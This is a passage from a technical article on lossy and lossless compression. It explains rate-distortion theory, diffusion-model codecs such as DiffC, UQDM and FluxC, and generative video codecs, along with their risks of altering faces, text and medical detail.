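At D = σ² the rate is zero, because the decoder can return the mean without receiving any bits. Solving for D gives D = σ²/4^R, so each additional bit per value divides the squared error by four. One bit reduces it to 25% of the variance, two bits to 6.25% and three bits to about 1.6%. The error never reaches zero with a finite number of bits, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits. Digital photographs and recordings have finite entropy because the camera or recorder has already rounded their values.

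Coding one value at a time is less efficient here too. The best one-bit code for a single Gaussian value sends only its sign, and the decoder returns a fixed positive or negative number, about 0.8 standard deviations from the mean. The squared error is then 36% of the variance. According to the formula, codes for long blocks could achieve the same error with 0.73 bits per value.

The best reconstruction also varies less than the original. Its variance is σ² − D, which at one bit per value is three quarters of the original variance. Similarly, reconstructed images with a low squared error can look flat or blurry, so some codecs are also designed for realism, meaning a close match between the distribution of reconstructions and that of real data.

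### What the theory can tell a scanner's designer

Rate-distortion theory can show how little Xerox stood to gain from wrong digits as such. Suppose a page contains 1,000 digits and an average of one may be wrong, so D = 0.001. By Fano's inequality, this permission saves at most

h(D) + D log₂ 9 ≈ 0.0146 bits per digit,

or about 15 bits for the whole page. That is less than two bytes, while Kriesel's smallest file was 21 kilobytes. Even ten wrong digits could save only 14 bytes. The limit holds for any source of digits, however predictable, if the distortion measure counts wrong digits and nothing else.

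Most of the saving from symbol matching must therefore come from discarding the small differences between copies of the same character. In principle, a compressor could keep that saving and still get every digit right, but it would have to recognise which symbols are the same character. The theorem puts no limit on the encoder's computing time and assumes that the encoder can calculate the distortion of every candidate. A scanner has to process pages quickly, and it has only a noisy image of the paper, not a list of the correct digits. If a smudged symbol could be either a 6 or an 8, the encoder can't calculate the distortion as measured by wrong digits, so the safest choice is to store the symbol's pixels.

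The designer has to choose the distortion measure, because the theory doesn't supply one. Counting wrong digits gives an error in a page number the same weight as an error in the dose of a medicine, and the average doesn't show where the errors are. A designer could give some digits more weight, or treat a wrong digit as much worse than an illegible one, as in the example with blanks. But the scanner would need information about what each number is for, and a measure of changed meaning is even harder to define for ordinary text.

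R(D) is only a lower limit on the bits needed for a given distortion. A badly designed or faulty encoder can use many more bits and still make errors that the extra bits could easily have prevented. The largest of Kriesel's three files was more than three times the size of the smallest, but it too contained wrong numbers.

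## One diffusion model as both a lossy and a lossless codec

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. A codec (a matched encoder and decoder) can use the same network to send a picture's coarse features first and its exact pixel values last. If the encoder stops early, the decoder uses the model to generate the missing detail, and the compression is lossy. If the encoder sends everything, the decoder recovers the picture exactly. Researchers outlined such a codec in 2020, but one step needed an infeasible amount of computation, so working versions did not appear until late 2024.

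### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts from a real picture x_0 and adds noise in T steps, giving ever noisier versions x_1, x_2 and so on up to x_T. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps. Each version is a mixture,

x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t × (Gaussian noise), with a_t² + s_t² = 1,

in which a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0. So x_1 looks just like the original and x_T looks like pure noise. The network receives x_t and learns to predict the noise in it. This amounts to estimating the original, since removing the predicted noise leaves an estimate of x_0.

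To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise. At each step it draws a slightly cleaner picture from p(x_(t−1)|x_t), a Gaussian whose centre depends on the network's current estimate of the original. During training the original, x_0, is available, so one can also calculate q(x_(t−1)|x_t, x_0), the distribution of the cleaner picture given x_t and x_0. Training brings p as close to q as possible.

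### The training loss as a code length

A language model gives the probability of a text directly. To get the probability of a picture from a diffusion model, one would have to add up all the noisy sequences that could lead to it, which is not feasible. Training therefore minimises an upper limit on the picture's ideal length, log₂(1/p(x_0)). This limit is the negative of what statisticians call the evidence lower bound:

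L = D(q(x_T|x_0)‖p(x_T)) + Σ D(q(x_(t−1)|x_t, x_0)‖p(x_(t−1)|x_t)) + log₂(1/p(x_0|x_1)),

averaged over the noise, with the sum running from t = 2 to T.

Each part corresponds to something the encoder would have to send. The KL divergence for x_T is practically zero, because x_T is almost pure noise whatever the picture. The divergences in the sum are the bits needed to steer the backward process toward this picture instead of a random one. The last part is the number of bits needed to specify the exact pixel values once the decoder has the nearly clean x_1. Ho and colleagues gave each of the 256 possible values the probability that a Gaussian assigns to a narrow interval around it, so arithmetic coding can send the values exactly.

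The total L exceeds the picture's ideal length by another KL divergence, between the actual distribution of the noisy versions given the picture and the distribution the model implies for them. That divergence is never negative, so the average of L over many pictures is at least the cross-entropy of the source and the model. The cross-entropy is at least the source's entropy, which is Shannon's bound for any lossless compressor, including a diffusion model.

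The cost of a single step has a simple form. The two Gaussians have the same spread, so their divergence depends only on the distance between their centres. Write γ_t for the signal-to-noise ratio a_t²/s_t², and x̂ for the network's estimate of the original from x_t. The step from x_t to x_(t−1) then costs

(γ_(t−1) − γ_t) × ‖x_0 − x̂‖² / (2 ln 2) bits.

The better the network's estimate of the original, the fewer bits the next version takes.

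### Sending a sample as a number

For L to be a real file size, the encoder needs a way to send a sample from q in about D(q‖p) bits to a decoder that knows only p. Writing out the sample would be very wasteful, because it consists of real numbers with endless digits, most of which describe random noise that nobody needs. Relative entropy coding avoids this by taking the noise from random numbers that both sides already share. (Relative entropy is another name for KL divergence.)

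The encoder and decoder start their random number generators from the same seed, so both can draw the same numbered list of candidates from p. The encoder, which also knows q, picks one by a random rule that favours candidates more likely under q than under p. The rule ensures the chosen candidate follows q. The encoder sends the candidate's number, and the decoder looks it up in its own copy of the list, much as in Shannon's random codebook.

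Suppose p is uniform between 0 and 1 and q is uniform between 0.5 and 0.625. The divergence is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The encoder can take the first candidate that falls in the smaller interval, which on average is the eighth. The entropy of that candidate's number is 4.35 bits, somewhat more than the divergence. *Lossy Compression with Gaussian Diffusion* (Theis, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) cites a method for any p and q that needs at most C + log₂(C + 1) + 5 bits on average, where C is the average divergence.

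The obstacle is the number of candidates, which grows roughly as 2^D, where D is the divergence in bits. A divergence of 16 bits takes about 65,000 candidates, and 100 bits takes about 10^30. Even a small picture needs thousands of bits. Splitting the message into small pieces makes the search manageable but adds overhead to every piece. The guarantee is 1,015 bits when 1,000 bits are sent at once, but 7,000 bits when they are sent as 1,000 one-bit pieces.

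### One thumbnail, from noise to exact pixels

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32×32-pixel colour thumbnails. Each has 3,072 colour values and takes 3,072 bytes uncompressed. Ho and colleagues calculated how many bytes their model would need to encode an average thumbnail.

The encoder and decoder draw the same x_T from their shared seed without sending any bits. Both run the network on it to get the same distribution p for the next version. The encoder uses the original to calculate q, picks a candidate and sends its number. The decoder looks up that candidate, so both sides now have the same slightly cleaner picture, and they repeat the procedure from there.

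If transmission stops at any point, the decoder still has a noisy version of the whole picture. It can return the network's estimate of the original, or it can continue from the noisy picture using the model's usual generation process. Ho and colleagues ran that process several times from the same noisy picture of a face. The results differed only in fine detail when the noise was slight, but when it was heavy they shared only large-scale features, and the model had invented the rest.

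| Sent so far | Size | What the decoder can return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 bytes | A random picture from the model |
| All noisy versions down to x_1 | 684 bytes | A picture with a typical error of 0.95 on the scale from 0 to 255 |
| The exact pixel values as well | 1,440 bytes | The original |

The middle row is still lossy, though hardly anyone could see the difference. The last 756 bytes, more than half of the file, correct errors of about one brightness level. The rows all use the same network and differ only in the number of bits sent.

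This is progressive coding. If a picture compressed with a diffusion model is cut off halfway through the file, it still decodes to the whole picture, but less accurately. Text compressed with a language model and cut off in the same way decodes to an exact first half, and the model has to generate the rest. Sending the intermediate versions of the picture need not take extra bits, because a noisier version contains no information about the original that a cleaner one lacks. *Scalable Differentially Private Data Compression via Diffusion and Stochastic Codes* (2026) likewise reports that sending the whole sequence takes roughly as many bits as sending its last step alone.

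Ho and colleagues calculated these sizes by assuming that a procedure for sending samples existed, and did not build the codec. Purely lossless compression can avoid relative entropy coding by using bits-back coding instead. As *Proteus* (2026) describes it, the encoder first takes some bits it has to send anyway, such as earlier pictures in compressed form, and uses them in place of random numbers to choose the noisy versions. It then encodes the picture given those versions, and finally the versions themselves. Once the decoder has the picture, it can work out which bits the encoder used to choose the versions, so those bits don't have to be sent separately.

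With this method, *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports an average of 2.37 bits per value on CIFAR-10, or 30% of the original size. FLIF, a conventional lossless format, needed 4.14 bits, or 52%. But the method needs some initial bits to start from, which add substantially to the compressed size when there is only one picture. It is also unsuitable for lossy compression on its own, because the decoder can recover these initial bits only if it has the exact picture.

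### Three ways to finish an incomplete picture

Theis and colleagues studied what happens when the encoder stops early, and named the method DiffC. They compared two ways for the decoder to complete the picture. It can continue the random backward process (ancestral sampling), or follow a fixed path from the noisy picture to a clean one (flow-based reconstruction). A third option, which Ho and colleagues had used, is to output the network's estimate of the original directly.

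For a single Gaussian value with variance 1, sent at one bit, the noisy version is √0.75 times the original plus noise of variance 0.25. The best estimate from it has an average squared error of 0.25 but, as in the previous section, only three quarters of the original variance. Ancestral sampling restores the full variance by adding fresh noise, which doubles the error to 0.5. Flow-based reconstruction returns the noisy value unchanged, because its variance is already 1, and has an error of only 0.27. Theis and colleagues proved that, for smooth distributions and a perfect model, the error of flow-based reconstruction approaches half that of ancestral sampling as the bit rate increases.

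Theis and colleagues tested DiffC on 64-by-64-pixel photographs, after removing 744 test pictures that were also in the training data. The model's lossless code length was 3.48 bits per value, or about 5,300 bytes per picture, but they found the flow-based reconstructions pleasing at around 0.2 bits per pixel, or roughly 100 bytes. On a standard measure of realism, DiffC clearly beat HiFiC, the leading generative image codec at the time. However, these rates were estimates based on the formula above, and the researchers called the method impractical in its current form. They suggested replacing the Gaussian noise with uniform noise, for which a much faster method already existed.

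### Rounding instead of searching

Universal quantization sends a number with uniform noise added, using one rounding step instead of a search through candidates. Suppose the number is 3.3 and the noise should lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The encoder and decoder draw the same random offset from that range, say 0.4. The encoder adds it to get 3.7, rounds to 4 and sends the 4. The decoder subtracts the offset and gets 3.6, an error of 0.3. With an offset of −0.2, the encoder would send 3 and the decoder would get 3.2.

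Over all possible offsets, the error is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 whatever the original number was, so the decoder receives exactly the kind of noisy value it needs. If the encoder uses the right probabilities for the rounded number, the average number of bits sent is the mutual information between the original value and its noisy version. The computation no longer grows exponentially with the number of bits.

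In *Progressive Compression with Universally Quantized Diffusion Models*, Yang, Will and Mandt (2024) built UQDM, a diffusion model based on this trick. At each step, they replaced the Gaussian q with a uniform distribution of the same mean and variance, and gave p a matching shape. The shared seed again supplies the starting noise, so the encoder doesn't have to send it. At each step, the encoder rounds and sends the rounded numbers by arithmetic coding. After the last step, it can send the exact pixel values in the same way, which makes the file lossless. On a CIFAR-10 thumbnail, the file was within 3% of the theoretical length L.

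UQDM worked best with about four steps rather than a thousand. Yang and colleagues estimate that each step in the basic version adds at least about a third of a bit per value, even when the network's estimate is good, because p never quite matches a uniform q. They reduced this overhead by having the network also predict the uncertainty of its estimate for each value, but more steps still made the files larger. On a toy dataset of points arranged in a spiral, UQDM needed about 8 bits per coordinate for lossless coding. A Gaussian diffusion model would in theory need 5.8, but that would require relative entropy coding at a scale where nobody can run it.

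On small photographs, UQDM was nevertheless more accurate than JPEG and JPEG2000 at every file size. BPG, a stronger conventional format, was better than UQDM on CIFAR-10 when files were small and worse when they were large. On the 64-pixel photographs, the quality of BPG and of another diffusion codec levelled off as files grew, but UQDM's kept rising. The basic version of UQDM took less than a second to encode or decode a thumbnail, while the improved version took about five minutes. It spent nearly all of that time building probability tables one after another, which parallel code could speed up considerably.

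*Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026) counts uniform-noise diffusion among the developments that have made compression with a single diffusion model practical, but *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026) says it has had "mixed success".

### Stable Diffusion and Flux

Soon after UQDM, Vonderfecht and Liu kept the Gaussian noise and made the search computationally practical (*Lossy Compression with Pretrained Diffusion Models*, 2025). They ran the first complete implementation of DiffC on three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and on the larger Flux, without retraining any of them.

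They solved this by sending about 16 bits at a time. At the noisy end of the process, where a step may carry only a quarter of a bit, they merged many steps into one. At the clean end, where a single step may carry thousands of bits, they randomly divided the picture's values into groups worth about 16 bits each. A custom program for the graphics processor handled each group in under 3 milliseconds, compared with 140 for existing software. A one-kilobyte file has about 500 groups, so the search took about a second and a half instead of more than a minute. For the same accuracy, files were less than 30% larger than with ideal relative entropy coding.

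On an Nvidia A40 graphics processor, the smallest model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, encoded a picture in under 10 seconds. Flux, with 12 billion parameters, could take more than five minutes, because the network itself is slow. Vonderfecht and Liu also tried sending a caption to guide the model, but for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, using the same bits to encode the picture directly gave better results.

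These codecs cannot recover the original pixels even if the encoder sends every step. Stable Diffusion and Flux work on a smaller set of numbers, called a latent representation, instead of pixels. A separate network (an autoencoder) converts the picture to this representation and back, and this conversion is lossy. The table gives the conversion error alone, on a standard set of photographs from Kodak. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures accuracy (higher is better), and the last column converts it to a typical error.

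| Model | PSNR | Typical error on the scale from 0 to 255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | 25.7 dB | 13 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 28.8 dB | 9 |
| Flux | 32.4 dB | 6 |

The encoder could append exact pixel corrections, but the errors are so large that these corrections would take far more space than in the thumbnail example. A model that works directly on pixels is therefore a better basis for a lossless codec.

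### Necessary information and model error

Kimishima and Zhou (2026) introduced FluxC, another codec based on Flux, in *Flux as a Codec*. Flux learned to remove noise along a straight line, where the noisy version at time t is (1 − t) times the original plus t times the noise. Vonderfecht and Liu had converted this to the older form with a_t and s_t, but FluxC uses the straight line directly.

Kimishima and Zhou show that this choice does not change the minimum cost of reaching a given signal-to-noise ratio, only how the bits are spread over the steps. In the limit of very small steps, the cost of stopping at a ratio γ is

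C = I(X;Y) + (1/(2 ln 2)) ∫ E‖x̂ − x*‖² ds, with s running from 0 to γ.

Here X is the original and Y is the noisy version at the stopping point. At each ratio s along the way, x̂ is the network's estimate of the original and x* is the best possible estimate. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the code length needed to send Y with a perfect model, and the integral is the extra length due to the network's errors.

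The formula follows from the number of bits a single step takes, which is proportional to the squared error of the network's estimate. That error is the sum of the error that even the best estimate would make and the squared distance between the network's estimate and the best one. By a theorem about Gaussian noise, adding up the unavoidable part over all ratios from 0 to γ gives exactly the mutual information.

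For a model that works on exact pixel values, we recover the bound for lossless codes as the noise goes to zero. The noisy version then identifies the picture with certainty, so the mutual information rises to the entropy of the source, and C becomes that entropy plus the extra bits caused by model error. The average length in the first section split the same way, into the entropy plus a KL divergence.

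For a lossy file, the bits are necessary only for sending this particular noisy version. Another kind of noise might give the same distortion with fewer bits. Theis and colleagues found that adding equal noise in every direction is not quite optimal even for Gaussian data, though it comes close.

FluxC is always lossy in practice. Flux's latent is made of real numbers, and the signal-to-noise ratio on the straight line, (1 − t)²/t², grows without limit as t approaches zero. Kimishima and Zhou therefore stop encoding at about t = 0.2, where the ratio is 16.

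In theory, flow-based reconstruction should use the first few bits of a very small file much better than ancestral sampling does. For a Gaussian value with variance 1, a random guess from the same distribution has an average squared error of 2. One hundredth of a bit lowers this to 1.97 with sampling and to 1.77 with the flow. The evidence from photographs was less consistent. The flow-based versions of FluxC improved faster at the lowest rates, but in one comparison with the older DiffC method, sampling gave more accurate pictures.

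Decoding is slow. On an Nvidia RTX 3090, FluxC took about 35 seconds to encode a 512-by-512-pixel crop of a Kodak photograph and almost ten minutes to decode it with the full flow. Returning the network's plain estimate instead cut decoding to 48 seconds. *Few-step Generative Models as Lossy Compression* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, adapts the method to models that need only a few steps.

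At 0.01 bits per pixel, such a photograph takes about 330 bytes. The plain estimate keeps more of the original layout but looks smooth, while the full flow looks more natural. At even lower rates, the flow may produce fine details that differ slightly from the original. Kimishima and Zhou warn that the decoder may invent or alter content, so nobody should use the pictures as evidence without further checks.

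## Video rebuilt from 0.02% of its data, and the price of realism

*Generative Video Compression* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes GVC, a system from TeleAI, China Telecom's research institute. In some cases GVC sends only 0.02% of a video's data, and a large generative model rebuilds the picture. The result looks much better than a conventional codec's video at the same size, but the model generates much of what the viewer sees. An extension of rate-distortion theory describes what must be given up to make a reconstruction look real.

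### Ten thousand bits per frame

GVC's encoder is a neural network that reduces a clip to compressed still frames, high-level descriptions of its segments and numerical features. The decoder is a video diffusion model. Some of the received data go directly into its noise-removal process, and the rest steer that process. Chen and colleagues compare ordinary compression to photographing a painting and sending the photo. They compare GVC to sending a description of the painting's composition and style, from which an "AI painter" makes a new one.

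The full-size model has 14 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 28 gigabytes, the same as 200 hours of 1080p video at 30 frames per second, compressed at GVC's lowest rate. The receiver must have the model before the first clip arrives, so the model is side information, and the 0.02% does not include it.

A 1080p frame has about 2.07 million pixels (1,920 × 1,080) and takes almost 50 million bits uncompressed at 24 bits per pixel. At GVC's lowest reported rate, 0.005 bits per pixel, an average frame takes 10,368 bits, or 1.3 kilobytes. In the LMCompress tests, lossless H.265 reduced static scenes to 21% of their size. At that ratio, a frame would take about 10 million bits, roughly a thousand times as many as with GVC.

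GVC's 10,368 bits per frame are too few to record even the noise from a camera's sensor. A frame has 6.2 million colour values. If noise changed only about 700 of them in unpredictable places, listing those places would use all the bits, and noise in real footage usually changes far more values. The decoder therefore has to invent most of the fine detail, such as the individual ripples on a lake.

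### GVC compared with HEVC

Chen and colleagues compare GVC with HEVC (the H.265 standard), this time in its usual lossy form. LPIPS measures perceptual error by comparing features that a neural network computes from the original and the reconstruction. The segmentation score measures how accurately a program can follow the outlines of objects through the video.

| Test | GVC | HEVC | Original video |
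| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LPIPS at 0.008 bits per pixel (lower is better) | 0.180 | 0.278 | 0 |
| Segmentation at 0.01 bits per pixel (higher is better) | 75.2 | 57.7 | 87.7 |

The rate of 0.008 is GVC's average on a standard set of test clips. On selected clips, conventional coding needed more than six times as many bits to match GVC's LPIPS. The segmentation result suggests that the outlines of the main objects mostly survive, but a car with the wrong number plate would score just as well. Chen and colleagues do not compare GVC with newer codecs or report its pixel accuracy.

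Decoding is slow at high resolution, even with a smaller model that has somewhat lower picture quality and bit savings. The table lists that model's decoding times for 29 frames, about one second of video.

| Resolution | RTX 4090 (consumer) | A100 (data centre) | H200 (data centre) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 480p | 1.35 s | 1.4 s | 1.13 s |
| 720p | 6.4 s | 5.5 s | 2.3 s |
| 1080p | 21.5 s | 18 s | 6.1 s |

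The same team later reduced the bit rate further by reusing content from earlier clips. *Generative Transmission* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an LPIPS of 0.185 at 0.006 bits per pixel, compared with 0.328 for HEVC at that rate. On one clip with little motion, reuse cut the rate from 0.0103 to 0.0035 bits per pixel with almost no change in LPIPS. In a separate test, reusing earlier computations shortened the average decoding time from 62.4 to 41.2 seconds.

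They also trained the decoder to handle lost data. When 30% of the packets went missing, LPIPS rose only from 0.175 to 0.203. A conventional decoder often freezes or shows broken blocks when packets are lost. This one fills the gaps with plausible content, which keeps the video watchable but may hide the loss from the viewer.

Chen and colleagues distinguish between transmitting data accurately, conveying the intended meaning and producing the desired effect at the receiving end. They design GVC for the third aim and do not claim that it returns the original video. The encoder sends different data depending on whether people will watch the video or software will analyse it. The proposed uses include ships with narrow satellite links, emergency rescue and remote surveillance. Giving up exact reproduction is reasonable when the alternative is an unwatchable picture or none. But surveillance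 may require identifying a person, and neither test in the comparison with HEVC measures whether GVC preserves identity.

### How the bits steer the model

*GVCC* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2026), a codec from Waseda University in Tokyo, uses an existing video generator, also with 14 billion parameters, without retraining it. The model removes noise in 20 steps, and in the first 17 the decoder also adds a little noise back. The encoder uses this added noise to carry its message.

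At each of these steps, encoder and decoder generate the same 16,384 random noise patterns from a shared seed. The encoder picks the 64 patterns that best match the difference between the original and the model's current estimate. For each, it sends a 14-bit number and one bit for the sign. The model represents a 33-frame clip as 9 compressed frames, so the total is

17 × 9 × 64 × 15 = 146,880 bits,

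or 0.0048 bits per pixel at 720p. The model's own steps keep the video plausible, and the chosen patterns push it toward the original. With random patterns instead, the model would produce a plausible video of something else.

Video can look better and yet be less accurate, as one of GVCC's comparisons shows. One version of GVCC used 0.052 bits per pixel and had a typical error of about 6 brightness levels on the scale from 0 to 255. DCVC-RT, a neural codec designed for accuracy, kept the typical error below 4 levels with about a third of the bits. But it did worse on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference from the original, scoring 0.215 against GVCC's 0.086 (lower is better). In a user study, people preferred another version of GVCC to DCVC-RT in 97% of comparisons.

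### The rate-distortion-perception function

Because reconstructions with a low squared error tend to look blurred, Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli added a second condition to Shannon's rate-distortion function in *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019). Their rate-distortion-perception function is

R(D, P) = min I(X;X̂), subject to an average distortion of at most D and a distance of at most P between the distributions of X and X̂.

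"Perception" is their term for realism. If P = 0, the reconstructions taken together have exactly the same distribution as real data. D compares each reconstruction with its own original, which P does not do. LPIPS also compares each reconstruction with its original, so it is a distortion measure despite being called perceptual.

Requiring realism can make a reconstruction more convincing, but adding a condition can't lower the minimum number of bits needed for a given distortion, so R(D, P) is never less than R(D).

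For a Gaussian source, the trade-off has a simple formula. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, give it in the form they derived with two colleagues in 2021. The lowest squared error at R bits per value is

D(R, P) = σ²/4^R + [σ − σ√(1 − 1/4^R) − √P]²,

where the bracket counts as zero if it would be negative. The first term is Shannon's minimum. The reconstruction that achieves it has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − 1/4^R), which is too small, and the bracket measures the shortfall. P is the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared difference one can get by pairing the values of one distribution with those of the other. For two Gaussians with the same mean, this is the squared difference of their standard deviations.

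### Realism at zero bits

At R = 0, the decoder receives nothing. It can minimise the squared error by always returning the mean, which gives an error of σ². For a picture, the mean would be a featureless blur. To make its output perfectly realistic, the decoder can instead draw a random sample from the source's distribution. The original and the sample are then independent, each with variance σ², so the average squared difference between them is 2σ². The formula gives the same result for P = 0.

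A perfect generative model therefore achieves perfect realism without receiving any information about the original. Its pictures would look real but would be unrelated to what the sender had.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) came close to this limit in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*. They found that existing generative codecs produce deformed objects and implausible scenes when pushed below their usual rates, and built a codec whose pictures still look natural down to 16 bits for a 256 by 256 pixel image. A vision-language model scored the results from 0 to 100. As the files shrank, scores for recognisable content stayed between 86.7 and 87.2, and scores for quality stayed between 69.2 and 70.7. Scores for consistency with the original fell from 61.5 to 17.2.

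In the first two of these tests, the judge saw only the reconstruction, much as the receiver of a file would. Neither score reflected the change in content. At 16 bits, decoding the same file with different random noise could change which objects appeared or where they were.

### The cost of realism at one bit

At higher rates, how much realism increases the error depends on what has to be realistic. The table gives the lowest squared error for a Gaussian source, as a multiple of the variance.

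| Bits per value | No realism required | Each value realistic | Whole sequences realistic, no shared randomness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.586 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.268 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0635 | 0.125 |

At one bit per value, making each value realistic on its own adds very little error. The decoder can multiply every value of the best reconstruction by 1/√0.75, or about 1.155, which restores the full spread and raises the error from 0.25 to 0.268. This is like increasing the contrast of a dull photograph.

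This stretching needs no random numbers, but at one bit per value, a decoder without them can return at most 2^n different sequences of n values. Each value has the right distribution, yet someone who saw enough of the sequences could tell them from real data. The decoder needs randomness to make whole sequences realistic. If the encoder does not know the random numbers, the lowest possible error is 2D(R), twice Shannon's minimum. For a Gaussian source, an extra half bit per value would halve this error, so realism requires either double the error or an extra half bit per value.

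### Why posterior sampling doubles the error

Given the message, some originals are more likely than others, and their probabilities form the posterior distribution. The decoder can return the mean of this distribution, which minimises the expected squared error, or draw a random sample from it.

Suppose the message leaves two equally likely values for a pixel, 0 and 10. The mean, 5, is always off by 5, so its squared error is 25. A random sample is right half the time and off by 10 the other half, so its average squared error is (0 + 100)/2 = 50.

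The factor of two does not depend on these numbers. Let m be the posterior mean, X the original and X̂ the sample. Given the message, X and X̂ have the same distribution but are independent, because the decoder knows nothing else about X. Their deviations from m therefore have the same average square and are uncorrelated, so

E(X − X̂)² = E(X − m)² + E(X̂ − m)² = 2E(X − m)².

In return, the samples are perfectly realistic, meaning that over many messages they have the same distribution as the originals. The decoder can use the ordinary encoder that minimises squared error and replace only the last step.

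No other decoder can do better if it must produce realistic sequences and shares no random numbers with the encoder. The error still splits into the same two parts, and by Shannon's theorem the first is at least D(R). The second, the error between m and the reconstruction, is also at least D(R). The theorem applies to the reconstruction just as it does to the original, because the reconstruction has the same distribution as the source and the message contains at most R bits per value about it. The total error is therefore at least 2D(R).

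Shared random numbers weaken the second half of this argument. The encoder can use the decoder's random choices to select a message that leads to a sequence closer to the original. Together, the message and the random numbers can specify the reconstruction with more than R bits per value, although the random numbers alone contain no information about the original. With enough shared randomness, the error at one bit falls from 0.5 to 0.268, even when whole sequences must be realistic. In the previous section, DiffC's flow-based reconstruction reached this figure using a shared seed.

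Requiring realism can also make errors in a video persist. Suppose the decoder gives a person the wrong face in the first frame, and later bits reveal the right one. If the whole video must look real, the face can't suddenly change, so the decoder has to keep the wrong one. Chen and Khisti call this error permanence. If each frame only has to look real by itself, the decoder can correct the face, but the video may flicker or jump.

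### Altered faces, text and medical scans

In *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, Hofer and Böhme (2024) call a detail a "miscompression" if it looks flawless but means something different from the original. They give a separate high-impact label to miscompressions that alter symbols, such as digits. The Xerox substitutions would fit that label, though those scanners contained no generative model.

Zeng and colleagues measured how well GVCC preserves a person's identity, using a face-recognition network that produces similar numbers for photographs of the same person. On eight frames from a test video, the reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.857, where 1 is a perfect match, and ranged from 0.765 to 0.937. The model's autoencoder alone scored 0.987, so most of the change came from compression and generation. Zeng and colleagues call the loss of identity moderate. The version they tested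 sends the first and last frame of each clip as compressed pictures, which probably helps to preserve faces. High-contrast text stayed almost unchanged in a controlled test of the same version.

A codec can score well on perceptual quality and still change a face. *A Spatiotemporal Semantic Importance-Guided Unified Compression and Editing Framework for AI-Generated Videos* (2026) compares several codecs on videos generated by Sora, Kling and Wan. Existing generative codecs changed the identity and shape of faces, while skin and background texture still looked plausible. On some of the videos, these codecs had the best scores on LPIPS, a perceptual metric.

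Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, found that such changes affect some groups more than others. They trained nine neural codecs on 64-by-64-pixel pictures of faces. As the bit rate fell, the codecs lightened the skin of African faces, while faces from other groups changed less. At one codec's lowest bit rate, about 80 bits per face, people's accuracy in labelling the original skin type of African faces fell by 32%. Measures of pixel accuracy did not reveal the problem because they were nearly identical across the groups.

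The codec in the human test had no special training for realism, so the skin lightening is not only a side effect of making pictures look real. In tests with an automatic classifier, diffusion codecs had the largest bias for skin type but the smallest for eye type. The classifier exaggerated the skin bias because it tended to label blurred dark skin as lighter, but the human labels confirm that the pictures changed.

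Training data explain part of the bias. More than 70% of the faces in one of the training sets were white. Training one codec on a racially balanced set reduced its bias at intermediate rates, but a second balanced set did not help. Training only on African faces with the darkest of six skin types preserved their skin colour better, but using this approach for all faces would require the encoder to have a separate model for each type.

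*A Survey on Medical Image Compression* (2025) explains that generative codecs remain experimental in medicine because they may add false structures or lose subtle signs of disease, such as tiny calcium deposits. They also lack a clear way to guarantee a limit on the worst possible error. Low average distortion would not be enough for a radiologist, since the average can be low even when a lesion is missing.

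### Proposed safeguards

Most of the proposed safeguards require designers to choose in advance which details the codec must preserve. For faces, *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) recommends including a face-recognition score in training, so that training penalizes the codec for changing identity. This should help with recognition, but the codec could still alter a scar or an expression that the recognition network ignores.

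A compressor can send the text in a picture separately from the rest of the image. *TextBoost* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) runs character recognition on the original picture and sends the small print and its position as a losslessly compressed list. The decoder, which is not a generative model, uses the list to help reconstruct the lettering. At comparable file sizes and pixel accuracy, this raised a standard text-recognition score by up to 60.6%. The method works because a few words take far fewer bits to send as text than as a picture. However, if the recognition program misreads a digit, the decoder may draw the wrong digit clearly.

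Zeng and colleagues, like Kimishima and Zhou, warn against using their codec's output as evidence. They add that in such contexts it should be labeled as a generative reconstruction. Viewers still couldn't tell from the label which details are wrong.

A receiver might be able to spot guessed details by decoding the same file in two ways. In *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion*, Wang, Bi and Zhang (2026) built a codec whose decoder has a single setting that moves between low squared error and high realism without changing the received bits. They designed it to let users choose a balance, but a receiver could also compare the two extremes. If a number plate is sharp in the realistic version and blurred in the low-error version, the model has probably guessed the characters.

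## Ten bits in place of a language model's answer

A receiver with a weaker language model can also rebuild a chatbot's answer from very few bits, if different wording is acceptable. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small model draft an answer, ask a larger model ten yes/no questions about it, and revise the draft. The sender transmits only the ten replies, which they report as 0.06% to 0.4% of the size of the larger model's full answer. But the receiver reads the small model's text, so the comparison makes sense only if two different texts can count as the same answer.

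### Questions that the receiver can regenerate

The method resembles the game Twenty Questions, in which 20 well-chosen questions can single out one object among about a million (2^20). The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the small model and Claude Opus 4.5 as the larger one. Haiku drafts a solution to a problem and writes ten questions about it, all at once. Opus answers each with yes or no, and Haiku uses the replies to write a final answer.

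The receiver has the problem and its own copy of Haiku as side information. It runs Haiku on the problem and gets the same draft and the same questions, so the sender doesn't have to transmit them. If the replies are predictable, arithmetic coding can shorten them. For example, if each reply is yes 80% of the time, ten replies would take about 7.2 bits on average.

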